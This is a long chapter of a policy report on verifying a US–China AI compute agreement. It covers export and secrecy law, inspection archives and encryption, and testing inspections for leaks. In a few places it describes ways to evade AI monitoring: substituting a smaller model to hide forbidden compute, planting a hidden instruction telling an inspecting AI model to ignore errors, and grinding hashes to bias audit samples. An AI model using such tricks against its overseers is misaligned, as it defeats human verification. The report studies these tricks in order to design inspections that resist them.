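The dispute over Chinese audit papers ended better for the inspecting party. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), an American regulator, must be able to inspect the auditors of Chinese companies that sell shares in New York. For more than a decade, Chinese authorities refused full access to the auditors' working papers, citing sovereignty and state secrets. In December 2020 Congress passed the Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act, which bans trading in a company's shares if the PCAOB cannot inspect its auditor for three years in a row. Congress later cut that period to two years.

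On August 26, 2022, the board signed an agreement with China's securities regulator and finance ministry. The board said it could choose which firms and audits to inspect without consulting China, see complete, unredacted audit papers, keep the information it needed, and interview the auditors directly. It could also pass information to the US Securities and Exchange Commission. Its inspectors could view a few items, such as personal data, but not keep copies. According to the Chinese regulator, however, the Americans would obtain the papers through Chinese authorities, who would also take part in the interviews.

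The two governments did not publish the agreement, so outsiders cannot tell which account is closer to the text. But the agreement worked in practice. More than 30 board staff spent about nine weeks in Hong Kong that autumn, examining eight audits by two firms. In December the board announced that it had received complete access. Its reports the following May described serious deficiencies in seven of the eight audits, which suggests that the Chinese side had not thoroughly removed damaging material from the papers.

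This arrangement was a version of the third clause, export after host review, that gave the Chinese side little power to delete material. Moving the meeting to Hong Kong helped because the papers left the mainland's legal system before the Americans read them but stayed on Chinese territory. The rule that inspectors could view personal data but not copy it could also suit customers' names in a data center's logs.

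The precedent is weaker than it appears, because the United States could have closed its stock market to some 200 Chinese companies, and neither side has a comparable threat in a reciprocal AI agreement. Companies with sensitive papers could also leave the market. Two weeks before the agreement, five large state-owned companies, including PetroChina and China Life, announced that they would withdraw from the New York Stock Exchange. They may have had several reasons, but withdrawing meant that the board could not inspect their future audits. A defense hall, by contrast, remains subject to a training limit unless the treaty allows it to withdraw.

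### What American law already restricts

Even without a treaty clause, the owners of the example site could not legally show a foreign inspector everything. American export rules cover technology and source code. If a foreign person in the United States sees controlled source code or hears an engineer explain a controlled process, the law treats this as an export to that person's country, known as a deemed export. Scher and colleagues mention the rule as a possible tool for containing dangerous AI research, but it would also apply to the inspectors.

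Many facts recorded in an inspection, such as a serial number or a total of chip-hours, are not controlled technology because they contain no information about how to design or build anything. Plenty of ordinary commercial code can also go to China without a license. But the rules are stricter for some recipients, including military intelligence organizations in China, so an inspector's employer may matter as much as what the data contains.

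The Commerce Department's export rules already include exceptions for other inspectors. One covers exports to the IAEA for safeguards. Another covers controlled technology that OPCW inspectors see or hear about at an American site, provided they protect business secrets. It excludes samples, in line with the law on laboratories. Each exception applies only to the organization it names, so an AI inspectorate would need its own.

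The export rules partly exempt encrypted data. Sending unclassified technology abroad does not count as an export if it is end-to-end encrypted to an approved standard and nobody intentionally stores it in China, Russia or another country under an American arms embargo. An encrypted copy of the logs could therefore go to a neutral site in Geneva, and the export would happen only when someone released the key. Storing the same copy in Beijing would count as an export of any controlled technology in it, even if nobody there could read it.

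For the defense hall, the International Traffic in Arms Regulations are a bigger obstacle. They control technical data about weapons and other military items, and they too treat disclosure to a foreigner as an export. The State Department's policy is to refuse such exports to China. Congress also suspended arms-export licenses for China in 1990. To lift the suspension, the president must report to Congress that doing so is in the national interest. Classified records face further restrictions.

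In January 2025 the Commerce Department created the first export control specific to model weights, covering those of unpublished models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. In May, two days before companies had to comply, it announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it in the meantime. It also promised a replacement, so a treaty should not depend on how the control list treats weights in any particular year. The general restrictions on dangerous users and uses can still apply to weights.

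Separate limits apply to personal information. A Justice Department rule that took effect in April 2025 restricts deals that give China and five other countries access to large amounts of Americans' sensitive data. The thresholds range from 100 people for genetic data to 100,000 for combinations of ordinary identifiers, such as email addresses linked to devices. Encrypting the data or removing names does not exempt it. The rule mainly covers commercial deals, such as selling data or hiring a supplier, and exempts official US government business and transfers that an international agreement requires or authorizes. A treaty inspection would probably be exempt, but a voluntary visit under a non-binding understanding or a contract with a Chinese company to maintain the network taps might not be.

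### What Chinese law already restricts

Article 36 of China's Data Security Law of 2021 forbids anyone in China to give data stored there to a foreign judicial or law enforcement body without official approval. A company that does so can be fined up to five million yuan, about $700,000, and lose its business license. The law defines data as any record of information, in electronic or other form, which, read literally, would include a hash.

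Article 36 would clearly cover American export officers. Avellar and Grunewald propose that chip owners upload documents to the US Commerce Department or an approved auditor before an inspection. Auditors would then take photographs stamped with the time and location, along with screenshots of inventory records. At a site in mainland China, the owner would need Beijing's permission to upload files to the department. It is less clear whether an international AI inspectorate would count as a law enforcement body. The article tells Chinese authorities to handle foreign requests under any treaty China has joined, so negotiators could settle the question in a treaty.

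A second set of rules depends on what the data contains. Companies that want to send "important data" abroad need a security assessment by the Cyberspace Administration of China, the regulator that questioned Nvidia about the H20. The assessment can take 45 working days after the regulator accepts the application, and longer in complicated cases. Since March 2024, companies have had to treat data as important only if the authorities have told them it is or published a notice saying so. A regulator could easily issue such a notice for data about large AI clusters.

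China's law on state secrets, revised in 2024, covers defense, science and technology, and the economy. Nobody may take or send a state secret abroad without approval, and officials decide what is secret. The counter-espionage law may frighten staff more. Since July 2023, its definition of espionage has included illegally providing documents or data related to national security and interests, even if nobody has classified them. An engineer who answered an American inspector's question in too much detail could not be sure of staying within the law.

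### One request for a week of logs

Suppose inspectors want one week of utilization logs for the commercial halls of the example site. Every minute, the host's software writes one line for each chip, listing the chip's number, its power use, the job it was running, the customer's account and any error messages. For 92,000 chips, that is about 927 million lines. At 100 bytes a line, the file would be about 93 gigabytes and would fit on a pocket drive.

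The next table shows how US and Chinese law apply to the file when inspectors from China inspect a site in the United States and when American officials inspect an identical site in China.

| Part of the log | American site | Chinese site |
|---|---|---|
| Chip numbers, times and power use | Probably not controlled technology | Approval under Article 36; a security assessment if the regulator calls it important data |
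| Error messages that quote code | Showing them is an export to China; the need for a license depends on the code and the recipient | The same approvals, plus China's own technology-export list, which includes some AI methods |
| Customer accounts | The bulk-data rule may apply if no treaty covers the transfer | A similar approval under the personal information law |
| Jobs run for a defense contractor | Arms-export rules may apply, and the State Department would normally refuse | Possibly a state secret |

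The American company's lawyers could release the first row fairly quickly. They would have to check the rest before releasing the whole file, because a single error message might quote controlled data from a contractor's aircraft design. A person reading one line a second would need 29 years to do this. Software could do it much faster, but the host would tend to set it to delete anything doubtful.

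In China, the company could not safely release even the first row by itself. It would ask its local regulator, which might consult the secrecy administration and the security ministry. If the log needed a security assessment, that would take 45 working days, or nine weeks. But the draft by Scher and colleagues gives a party five days to clarify a concern about its compliance. In nine weeks, 1,000 hidden chips running at half speed could complete two forbidden runs and most of a third.

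A summary would be much easier for both hosts to send than the full log. The week's total is about 15.5 million chip-hours, of which roughly 10.1 million served customers and 5.4 million went to research. Those three numbers and a hash of the full log contain no code, names or military data. The American host could probably send them under existing rules. The Chinese host would still need approval, but an official could read the whole message in a few seconds. The log could stay at the site under both sides' seals, and inspectors could read randomly chosen lines there.

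Opening a line for Chinese inspectors at the American site would still be a deemed export if the line contained controlled code. The host's software could avoid most such cases by writing error messages to a separate file that only the verification cluster would read.

### What new laws would have to supply

Signing a treaty would not remove all these obstacles. In the United States, some treaties have no force in domestic courts until Congress passes a law to implement them. The Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in April 1997, but Congress did not pass the implementing law until October 1998, and inspections of American commercial plants did not start until 2000. A similar delay would be unworkable for an AI agreement that sets deadlines in hours. Negotiators could avoid it by making the treaty take effect only after both countries have passed their implementing laws.

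Congress might also have to set rules for search warrants, as it did in the chemical law. If an owner refuses a challenge inspection under that law, the U.S. Code requires the government to get a criminal search warrant from a judge, based on probable cause. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) argues that warrants and inspection bodies would probably have to be international, to avoid both lax self-policing and overreach by foreign authorities. An American court is unlikely to accept a foreign warrant for a search in the United States. An AI law could instead keep a judge on call, since the draft allows only 24 hours, and specify what evidence a rival's intelligence service must submit.

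Owners will also want compensation for leaks. The U.S. Code's *Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation* allows them to sue the US government if OPCW staff take their property without just compensation. A claim over a stolen AI model could run to billions of dollars, and the owner might struggle to prove that the inspectors were responsible. The same law forbids the government from requiring companies to waive constitutional rights as a condition of a contract or benefit. If an AI law included that rule, the Army could not require companies that build data centers on its bases to consent in advance to warrantless searches.

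The Commerce Department could write an exception for AI inspectors, as it did for the OPCW, and would not need a new statute to do so. Exempting the defense hall's arms-export data would be harder because of the 1990 suspension. Congress would also have to protect hosts from lawsuits by customers whose contracts promise confidentiality.

China would need to match each of these measures. The Standing Committee of the National People's Congress must ratify treaties that conflict with Chinese law. It could then give ongoing approval to export a fixed list of data, and name one authority to handle every other request within days instead of nine weeks. Staff would need a written guarantee that answering inspectors' questions within the agreed limits is not espionage. Without that guarantee, honest employees would have good reason not to answer, and inspectors could easily take their silence as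 a sign of guilt.

Baker found that nuclear negotiators felt pressure to avoid anything that required new legislation. He recommends starting with a limited verification system that has flexible legal authority, so that governments can expand it later. A first AI agreement could follow that advice by allowing only weekly totals, hashes and verdicts to leave the country. The full logs would be kept under joint seal for a year, with a fixed date for opening them. Both countries' laws would also have to authorize a shutdown if the host missed that date. Otherwise, a company ordered to turn off 100,000 chips could go to court and keep them running during the case.

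## Storing inspection data and controlling who sees it

A year of utilization logs from the example site would show a spy how the site grew and when its owners trained each large model. The two sides have to agree on who keeps each record, who can open it and when to destroy it. They have to do this before inspectors collect anything, because a host can control a log in its own vault but cannot take back a copy that a rival government already has.

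### Storing less, and closer to home

A verification cluster can rerun a job only if someone has kept the inputs and outputs. At a site that serves customers, these may include medical records or classified intelligence. Some AI companies also offer customers "zero data retention", which would conflict with keeping prompts for inspectors. In an appendix, Baker and colleagues list five ways to reduce the exposure of this data, and an agreement could combine them. The last column of the table includes some inferences that are not from the appendix.

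| Option | How it would work | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Exempt small customers | A customer with little data simply vouches that its use complied | The customer may not know which model answered its requests |
| Let customers keep their own logs | They submit the logs when asked | Suits large organizations better than small ones |
| Keep records briefly | The host deletes them after perhaps a few days if nothing looks wrong | Inspectors cannot follow up a late tip |
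| Store records securely and locally | They stay encrypted in a guarded data center, or in the data owner's country | The local government can block access |
| Keep only a random sample | The inspecting party picks from a list of hashes, and the host stores the matching records | A host that learns the choice too early could change its behavior |

A host could hide a large violation behind the exemption for small customers only if an impractical number of them lied, and any of them could report it. Inspectors would still have to check the identities of a few customers to make sure they really were small. A host could also answer requests with a smaller model than the declared one and use the saved computing power for a forbidden job, and even an honest customer might not notice the substitution.

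Sampling could greatly shrink the archive, but only if the host cannot influence the sample. Suppose the host had to keep every record whose hash fell in a range that covers one in 1,000. It could fill the archive with harmless records by altering a few pixels of an image in a request until the record's hash fell in that range, which would take about 1,000 tries. Baker and colleagues therefore think it may be more feasible for the inspecting party to choose blindly from hashes that the host has already submitted.

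Storing records costs too little to justify deleting them early. Baker and colleagues estimate that storage would add about 0.01 percent or less to the cost of running a model. If the 60,000 chips that serve customers at the example site each produced 2,000 tokens a second, at three bytes a token, a month of answers would fill about 930 terabytes. At Baker and colleagues' price of $90 for two terabytes, the drives would cost about $42,000, compared with about $86 million to rent the chips for that month. The host could also reuse the drives.

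### Who can open and search the archive

If only the host has the key to an encrypted archive, it can refuse to open it, much as Iran withheld its sealed camera recordings after 2021. If the inspecting party has the key, it can read everything without asking. The two sides could instead split the key into two parts that reveal nothing about it unless combined. A trusted device would give the host a random number as long as the key, and give the inspecting party the result of combining that number with the key bit by bit. The inspecting party could then not read the archive secretly, though the host could still block access by withholding its part.

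A neutral custodian could break the deadlock by holding one of three shares of the key. The key is set as the height at which a straight line crosses the vertical axis of a graph, and the host, the inspecting party and the custodian each receive a different point on that line. Any two of them can work out the line and so the key, but one point alone is consistent with every possible key. If the host refused to open a log on the agreed date, the other two could open it together.

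They could also open the archive secretly, if the rival had bribed the custodian. Keeping the only copy in the host's building would prevent this, because the key is useless without the archive, but the host could then refuse access. For commercial logs, a second copy at the custodian's site is probably worth the risk. The owners of the defense hall would be more likely to insist that nobody open its records without them, and to accept a shutdown if they refused to open them.

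An analyst who can search a whole archive learns far more than one who reads a few random lines. For example, one query for the hours when the research halls ran at full power could reveal the dates of all the site's large training runs. The agreement could allow only queries on an approved list, run by a program that both sides have examined.

Daley also wants the inspected party to receive auditable evidence of how others have handled its information. The archive could record each query in a chain of hashed entries, like a warhead's passport, and send the host the latest hash each day, so that nobody could secretly remove a query. The host could read the queries themselves after 90 days, but should not see them sooner because they would show what the inspectors suspect.

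### How long to keep records and how to delete them

A schedule for the example site might look like this:

| Record | Who keeps it | How long |
|---|---|---|
| Customers' prompts and answers | Host or customers | Seven days, unless inspectors challenge them |
| Training code and data | Host | Until the verification cluster has checked the run |
| Copies inside the verification cluster | Guards from both sides | Until the cluster reports its result |
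| Utilization logs | Host, under both sides' seals | One year |
| Hashes, verdicts and weekly totals | Both governments | As long as the agreement lasts |

If the host keeps prompts and answers for only seven days, the inspecting party has to choose its challenges within that time. If a whistleblower reported a forbidden job three months later, the prompts and answers would be gone, and their hashes would prove little by themselves. But the utilization log would still show which chips had been busy and for which account. Deletion deadlines should pause when a result is ambiguous. Baker and colleagues expect inspectors to ask for clarification then, and perhaps to examine the suspicious activity more closely afterward. The host would therefore have to keep the related records until the matter was settled.

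Deletion is hard to prove. If both sides know a drive's capacity, the host can test for it by filling the drive with random data it chooses and then reading all of it back. A drive that returns every bit has no room left for the old records. For a one-terabyte drive that handles 500 megabytes a second, writing takes about 33 minutes and reading takes as long again. This test could confirm that the verification cluster had erased the host's model, unless the cluster contained hidden memory, but it could not show that nobody had copied the model earlier. A host should therefore assume that a rival government will permanently keep anything it receives, whatever the agreement requires.

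### Why old records become more revealing

Daley warns that future AI systems may extract more from stored data. Later events can also make old measurements easier to interpret. Suppose a rival has three years of hourly power readings from the example site but cannot tell one training run from another. The company then publishes a paper that mentions when it trained an old model and on how many chips. The rival can find that run in the readings and use it as a pattern to identify others, without collecting any new readings.

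Some inspection records stay sensitive much longer than others. A training schedule is worth little to a competitor once the model is on sale, but the walls and power lines around a defense hall may stay the same for 20 years. Giving both records the same expiry date would protect the schedule for longer than necessary and the hall too briefly. Another reason to leave building plans at the site is that they may stay sensitive for so long.

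### Encryption that has to last

A rival may also copy records that it cannot read yet. An archive typically encrypts its files with a fast method such as AES, then protects the AES key with public-key encryption, which lets people exchange secrets without first sharing a secret key. The most common public-key systems rely on mathematical problems that a large quantum computer could solve. Post-quantum encryption relies on problems that researchers believe such a computer could not solve.

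Mathematical flaws in current cryptography are now a concern alongside quantum computers. In a joint statement with OpenAI on December 5, 2026, Anthropic (2026) disclosed that each company, while testing unreleased models, had found such flaws in some cryptography that the internet relies on. The companies did not name the affected algorithms, but the flaws do not affect the US government's post-quantum standards. The companies see no immediate threat to the public, but they have moved up their own switch to post-quantum encryption from several years away to the first half of 2027. Tsai (2026), in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*, quotes a warning that the US National Security Agency had published three days earlier that adversaries are already collecting encrypted information to decrypt when they can.

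A rival who copies an encrypted inspection archive could keep the copy until it can break the encryption. Re-encrypting the original files with a stronger method would not protect that copy. An encrypted log in Geneva, which American export rules might allow, would face this risk for as long as its contents mattered, so the host should use post-quantum encryption from the start.

The newer methods may fail too. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes an attack, found with an AI model, that significantly weakens HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers. No system in use was affected, but an inspectorate that had relied on such a scheme could no longer be sure that its signed camera footage was genuine. Otto's *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (2026) concludes that being able to switch algorithms matters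 more than trusting any one of them. An archive could also encrypt each file with two unrelated methods, so that a thief would have to break both. Neither precaution protects a stolen copy once both methods have failed, so the host should also keep fewer records and delete them sooner.

For moderate amounts of data, the two sides could encrypt with a one-time pad, which doesn't depend on unproven mathematics. The pad is a random key as long as the message. The sender combines it with the message bit by bit and never uses it again. Without the pad, the encrypted data could equally be any message of that length, so no computer can recover the original. A year of the example site's logs, at 93 gigabytes a week, comes to about 4.8 terabytes, so the pad would fit on three two-terabyte drives. Destroying those drives would make every encrypted copy of the logs permanently unreadable. But guards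 would have to protect the pad as carefully as the logs, because a spy who copied it could still decrypt them.

### Article X and its conflicting duties

Storing inspection data carefully does little to protect it if the agreement requires whoever keeps the data to share copies. Article X of the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues requires the technical body to protect commercial, industrial, security and state secrets, and limits inspectors on a challenge inspection to pertinent findings. But it also requires the body to give the United States and China everything, unfiltered.

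Scher and colleagues believe that both powers will insist on verification based on their own analysis, and that two independent efforts provide useful redundancy. It is reasonable for a government to want its own analysis, because an official who could filter the evidence before the government saw it could also hide a violation, perhaps under pressure from the violator, and the government might never find out.

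The clauses are compatible if inspectors filter the data, leaving unrelated secrets at the site. The technical body would then send the two powers whatever the inspectors brought back, and protect it from everyone else. Scher and colleagues seem to intend something like this, since they write in a footnote that the technical body should have access only to the information it needs, and not to military secrets or sensitive user data on the chips. This works well for chip counts, hashes and verdicts.

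The sharing clause does not work for information that the technical body needs but one of the two powers must not see. Suppose a Chinese engineer reports a hidden cluster. Article X requires the technical body to protect the engineer's identity, but the sharing clause, read literally, would give the name to Beijing. The draft allows anonymous reports, though the details of a report may be enough to identify its author. China would also receive American satellite images of suspected Chinese sites, and could learn from them how much American satellites can see.

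Negotiators could write the sharing clause to exclude model weights, whistleblowers' identities and intelligence supplied by governments. American and Chinese analysts could examine the originals of other sensitive evidence in a secured room, without taking copies. Each government would still reach its own judgment, as Scher and colleagues want. But the analysts would find it harder to compare the evidence with their own government's secret intelligence, because they would have to bring that intelligence into a shared building or rely on memory.

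Other countries would still get a poor deal. The register of a data center in France would go to both the United States and China, but the clause would not give France the right to see American or Chinese registers.

### The IAEA's promises and Iran's accusations

The draft's wording on secrets resembles that of the IAEA's model safeguards agreement, which requires the agency to take "every precaution" to protect commercial and industrial secrets. The model agreement also bars the agency from sharing what it learns with other states, except for specific information that its governing board needs. According to Scher and colleagues, the agency's staff have a duty of confidentiality and face criminal penalties for leaks. The agency has to protect the more than a million pieces of encrypted data that its 1,400 cameras and 400 radiation and other sensors collect.

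The agency also receives information from its members' intelligence services. Governments have given it satellite images and documents, including some on undeclared enrichment in Iran, and intelligence led it to request a special inspection in North Korea. In June 2025 Iran objected to this practice in a note published as IAEA's *Communication from the Permanent Mission of the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025). Iran complained that the agency's main findings about it came from documents supplied by Israel, and called those documents unsubstantiated.

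Iran has also accused the IAEA of leaking information. In November 2026 Mohammad Eslami, the head of Iran's atomic energy organization, told the Russian broadcaster RT that the agency's director general, Rafael Grossi, was "relaying information" to Iran's enemies. Haberler's *İran Atom Enerjisi Kurumu Başkanı, Grossi'yi düşmanla gizli bilgi paylaşmakla suçladı* (2026) specifies that he meant secret or sensitive information. Prensa Latina's *Iran accuses IAEA of sharing information with its adversaries* (2026) cites no evidence for the accusation and reports that the agency did not immediately respond. The online encyclopedia entry *Iran's disclosure of confidential IAEA documents* repeats an earlier claim that the agency gave documents to Israel, but such an entry is weak support for an allegation of espionage.

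There is better evidence of an inspected country obtaining inspectors' secrets. On May 31, 2025, the IAEA told its members that it had "conclusive evidence" that Iran had obtained highly confidential agency documents, according to NDTV's *Iran Obtaining Confidential Docs Shows Poor Cooperation*. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Analysis of the IAEA's Comprehensive Iran NPT Safeguards Report May 2025* notes that the documents included questions inspectors planned to ask on upcoming visits. Both accounts rely on the agency's own report. If that report is right, an AI inspectorate would have to keep its plans from the host as carefully as it guards the host's secrets.

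Confidential reports also reach journalists. On November 13, 2026, the UN nuclear agency sent its members a confidential report on Iran, and the Associated Press saw it the same day, according to Naharnet's *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026). A short report that goes to many governments should therefore contain only information the host could accept being published.

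Even an unproven accusation can damage an inspectorate. Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. According to the IAEA (2025), the agency had decided by the end of that month to withdraw all its inspectors for safety reasons, and on July 2 Iran enacted a law suspending cooperation with it. The bombing is enough to explain the law, even if no inspection data leaked. But a host under attack will naturally suspect people who have maps of its sites, and American planners used UNSCOM's data to choose targets in Iraq. An honest inspectorate could answer such suspicions better if the host could audit a log of every search of the inspection data, though the log would not cover what inspectors remembered or photographed.

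### Sharing only with the originator's consent

Intelligence agencies often share secrets under the third-party rule, also called originator control, which bars the receiving agency from passing information on without the supplying agency's permission. Scher and colleagues suggest adapting such practices to protect what inspectors learn about AI research.

The host would count as the originator of inspection data. Chinese officials could use the American chip register to check compliance, but would need American consent before giving it to the army, a Chinese chipmaker or another country. The restriction would also have to cover any analysis based on the register. Otherwise, officials could pass on a summary.

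The rule would need exceptions. A host that had violated the agreement would never consent to releasing evidence against it, so the inspecting party must be free to show that evidence to the Executive Council. Originator control can also keep information from oversight bodies, so people who investigate leaks would need guaranteed access.

Applying the rule to intelligence from governments could be unfair to the accused. If Washington gave the technical body a satellite image and refused to let China see it, China would have to answer a charge without knowing the evidence. One compromise would let secret intelligence justify an inspection but bar the council from finding a violation without evidence that the host can examine.

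Allies have a strong reason to follow the rule, since an agency that breaks it may receive less intelligence in future. Rivals under a treaty have less reason to follow it, because a host that stopped supplying its register after a leak would itself be violating the agreement. The treaty could strengthen their reason by allowing the host to respond in some other way.

### Noticing and punishing a leak

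The draft treats disclosing a whistleblower's identity without authorization as a violation, for which the Executive Council can require more monitoring, take away AI hardware or call for sanctions. Article X sets no comparable penalty for leaks of inspection data. Even if it did, the United States and China could each block penalties for their own leaks, because the council decides by consensus.

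The chemical weapons inspectorate has a more developed procedure for handling breaches of confidentiality. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention's confidentiality annex, the Director-General must promptly investigate when a member state alleges a breach, and must discipline staff who broke the rules. In serious cases, the Director-General can waive their immunity so a national court can try them. A confidentiality commission, appointed by the conference of member states, considers disputes between a state and the organization. The organization is not liable for breaches by its staff, so a company that lost a secret formula could not claim damages from it.

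An AI agreement could create a similar commission, but under the present draft much of the data would go to American and Chinese government analysts, whom a Director-General could not discipline. The commission would therefore need the power to change how the host supplies its data. After a leak of the chip register, for example, the commission could let the host show future versions only on site, though the host would still have to prove as much as before. If a leak entitled the host to stop inspections, the host could publish its own data and blame the inspectors.

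Most data thefts are hard to notice because the original stays in place. To trace a leak, a neutral custodian could give each recipient a slightly different copy of the register. If the custodian chose 20 pairs of entries and varied the order within each pair, it could make 2<sup>20</sup>, or more than a million, distinct copies. If a copy were published, the order of its entries would show which recipient it was made for, but not who had taken it. The custodian should choose the order rather than the host, because a host that knew the marks could leak a rival's version itself.

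A thief with two copies could compare them and remove many of the marks, and a report that contains only three totals is too short to hold any. Marks also would not reveal that a government had kept the register secret and used it to plan attacks. In that case, the host might have only indirect evidence, such as unusual searches in the archive's log or the testimony of a defector.

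## Testing for leaks and deciding whether to accept what remains

Leaks are hard to notice after they happen, so both sides should test for them before relying on an inspection system. Tests can show roughly what a rival would learn from each check and how much cheating the check would miss, but not whether the remaining leakage is acceptable. Researchers disagree about that, partly because they disagree about how dangerous AI is.

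### Rehearsals

In the late 1980s, while negotiators were drafting the Chemical Weapons Convention, Britain held practice challenge inspections at its own military sites. British officials concluded that managed access could protect most unrelated secrets and still give inspectors useful evidence.

Starting in 2007, Britain and Norway rehearsed dismantling a nuclear warhead under inspection. In exercises in Norway, the Norwegians played a state with nuclear weapons and the British played inspectors from a state without them. A radioactive source stood in for the warhead's plutonium, so a mistake could not reveal a real design. The two countries also built an information barrier together. Seals and escorts could show that nobody had swapped the dummy during the process, but they cannot prove that an object was a real warhead to begin with. Inspectors of AI systems would have the same problem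 if a host showed them a harmless model instead of the one it uses.

The owners of the example site could rehearse a chip count with their own cleared staff. Before the visit, they would secretly move 1,000 chips to another building and list 20 facts that inspectors do not need, such as the number of guards or the names of customers. Some of the staff would play honest inspectors, and others would play intelligence officers who join the visit and write down everything they learn. If the intelligence officers learned nine of the 20 facts, the owners could change the route, cover more screens and try again. The owners should also record whether the honest inspectors still noticed the missing chips, because restrictions that prevent every leak could also prevent inspectors from checking the count.

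A rival has no reason to believe a test that the host ran on itself. Two governments could instead hold a joint rehearsal in a commercial data hall that holds no customer data, running a model whose weights are already public. They could also run the same tests separately and compare results. Singapore and Korea AI Safety Institutes (2026) did this to test whether AI agents leak data during ordinary office tasks. They agreed on 12 scenarios, but each institute built its own testing system. None of the three agents completed every scenario both correctly and safely.

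Daley wants joint testing to start before governments have fixed their treaty positions. He cites as a precedent the Group of Scientific Experts, which spent two decades developing and testing methods that later became part of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty's verification system. He concedes that AI moves too fast for a 20-year program, so he proposes short exercises that testers can repeat and revise. The first exercises might be national or unofficial. Laboratories, chipmakers, cloud companies, government agencies and independent scientists would test what each system detects, what it leaks and how quickly it gives warning.

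### Hostile testing

Rehearsals mainly test people and procedures. To test equipment, both sides need skilled attackers. One team would play the inspecting party and try to get a secret out through a gateway or a power meter. Another would play the host and try to hide a forbidden run from the same device. Cankaya has sought similar testing of a design on paper by publishing a working draft, *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, and asking outside experts to find its flaws. The draft's defenses include cutting computers off from outside networks, repeating calculations on several kinds of trusted hardware, and wiping memory.

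A detailed report on a successful attack would also show others how to cheat. Daley therefore proposes giving the most sensitive tests to a panel of cleared or jointly trusted experts, who would keep their methods secret but publish their conclusions and the range of uncertainty. The two sides would agree beforehand on what kind of attacker to assume. Testers would disclose who paid them, and other teams would repeat the work.

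A test that finds no leak is weaker evidence than it seems. If an attack works one time in a hundred, 300 independent attempts have about a 95 percent chance of revealing it, the same chance that checking 300 register entries has of revealing 1,000 missing chips. But this calculation assumes that the attack stays the same, and a rival's engineers will drop an attack that fails and invent another. *Checking Leakage Witnesses versus Certifying Bounded Non-Leakage* (2026) makes a similar distinction for language models. A tester can prove that a model leaks with one prompt that extracts the secret, but certifying that it is safe requires showing that the chance of a leak stays below a limit for every prompt in a declared range. Engineers might be able to certify a simple power meter this way, but a programmable device connected to thousands of chips accepts far too many different inputs.

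### Measuring what answers reveal

Daley cites recent work on minimal disclosure that measured and reduced leakage in six narrowly defined verification tasks. He adds that the work does not show an entire inspection system could keep its secrets from a state. He would also test what leaks when inspectors ask repeated questions or combine the answers with other data.

*Agentic Witnessing* (Rowstron, 2026) calculates a limit for repeated questions. In Rowstron's system, an AI model reads the host's private files inside a protected computer and answers the inspecting party's questions with "true", "false", "unsure" or "error". In a trial, the system checked five general properties of the code behind 21 computer science papers, such as whether the code implemented what the paper described. When Rowstron deliberately gave it the wrong code, it detected the mismatch.

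Even one-word answers could give away an encryption key if the inspecting party asked whether the first bit was 1, then the second, and so on. Rowstron therefore limits each session to about 40 questions. Each answer is one of four options and carries at most two bits, so a session can reveal at most about 80 bits. Rowstron considers this too little to reconstruct a 256-bit key, which is true for one session, but four sessions could reveal about 320 bits. An agreement with quarterly inspections would need to limit how much the answers could reveal about each secret over the agreement's lifetime, and the host would have to change its keys regularly.

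Counting bits also doesn't measure how sensitive each answer is. A single "true" could confirm that the defense hall works for an intelligence agency, so the host needs to approve the questions as well as limit their number. The host could also cheat, such as by hiding an instruction in its files for the AI model to ignore errors. Rowstron's system cannot prevent this, but it keeps a permanent record of what the model read, which could later prove the fraud.

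Some checks cannot be leak-proof without outside help. In *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?*, Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız (2026) studied claims that depend on a human judgment or an experiment as well as on calculation. Suppose a company claims that its secret molecule passes every safety test. The company could invent the test results, so a skeptical buyer has to send the molecule to a laboratory, and so learns what it is. Chiesa and colleagues proved that for some claims of this type no protocol can keep the secret, even if both sides may compute for much longer than the original calculation took. The result also covers debates in which two AI systems argue before a judge.

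If the laboratory signs its results, the company can prove that it holds a genuine signed result without showing what the laboratory tested. An AI agreement that required experts to judge whether a secret model was dangerous could use the same method. However, the experts would see the model, and both governments would have to trust them to sign only honest judgments.

To measure what a rival could learn by combining sources, the host could give two groups of analysts the same satellite images, job advertisements and publications, but give only one group the inspection reports. Both groups would then guess facts that the host already knows. If the analysts without the reports named the right month for a model's release one time in 12, and those with the reports one time in three, the reports would have made a correct guess four times as likely, a gain of two bits. The host would have to repeat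 the test as analysis tools improve.

### What the host must be able to check

Daley wants the host to be able to verify what the inspecting party collected, kept and disclosed, because he doesn't consider a promise to ignore unneeded information sufficient. He calls this requirement "filterability", meaning that the evidence of compliance must be separable from everything else, both technically and institutionally.

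The idea builds on what Vaynman calls demonstrable control over information in *Better Monitoring and Better Spying*. A camera that can only record at a fixed, low resolution gives more control than one with an adjustable lens, and a sensor that the host can see is switched off gives more than one that might always be running. The host also needs proof of what a device can do. Providing it may require the inspecting party to reveal how its best equipment works, which it may not want a rival to know.

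The host could check collection quite well. With an optical splitter, for example, it could compare every hash that leaves the site with its own records. It could check some kinds of disclosure with a tamper-evident log of searches, but it could not check what a rival government had kept. Daley limits his demand to the agreed channels and accepts that some leakage is unavoidable.

The IAEA's record is somewhat reassuring, though it can't include leaks that nobody discovered. An older source that Baker quotes found no substantiated case since 1970 of the agency disclosing safeguards information, and no complaint of such disclosure from an inspected government. Iran has complained since then, but without publishing proof.

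### When a deal can survive some leakage

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) uses game theory to work out when two rivals can accept inspections that leak. In its model, one state could secretly arm, and the other could respond with its own buildup, sanctions or war. Both would save money by agreeing not to race. The state that might arm can open itself to monitoring, or stay closed and leave its rival with only spies and satellites. Opening up makes cheating easier to detect but may also help the rival in a later conflict.

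A deal has to meet two requirements, which Coe and Vaynman call transparency and security. The transparency requirement is that monitoring must be good enough to make cheating unattractive. The security requirement is that the inspecting party must not learn so much that it would rather break the deal and exploit the information. If inspections leaked nothing, some level of monitoring would always make a deal possible, however tempting it was to cheat. If they leak a lot, there may be no level that meets both requirements.

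A simplified version of their mathematics leaves out the discount on future payoffs and assumes that inspections do not change what cheating is worth. The host complies if

[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λG − k

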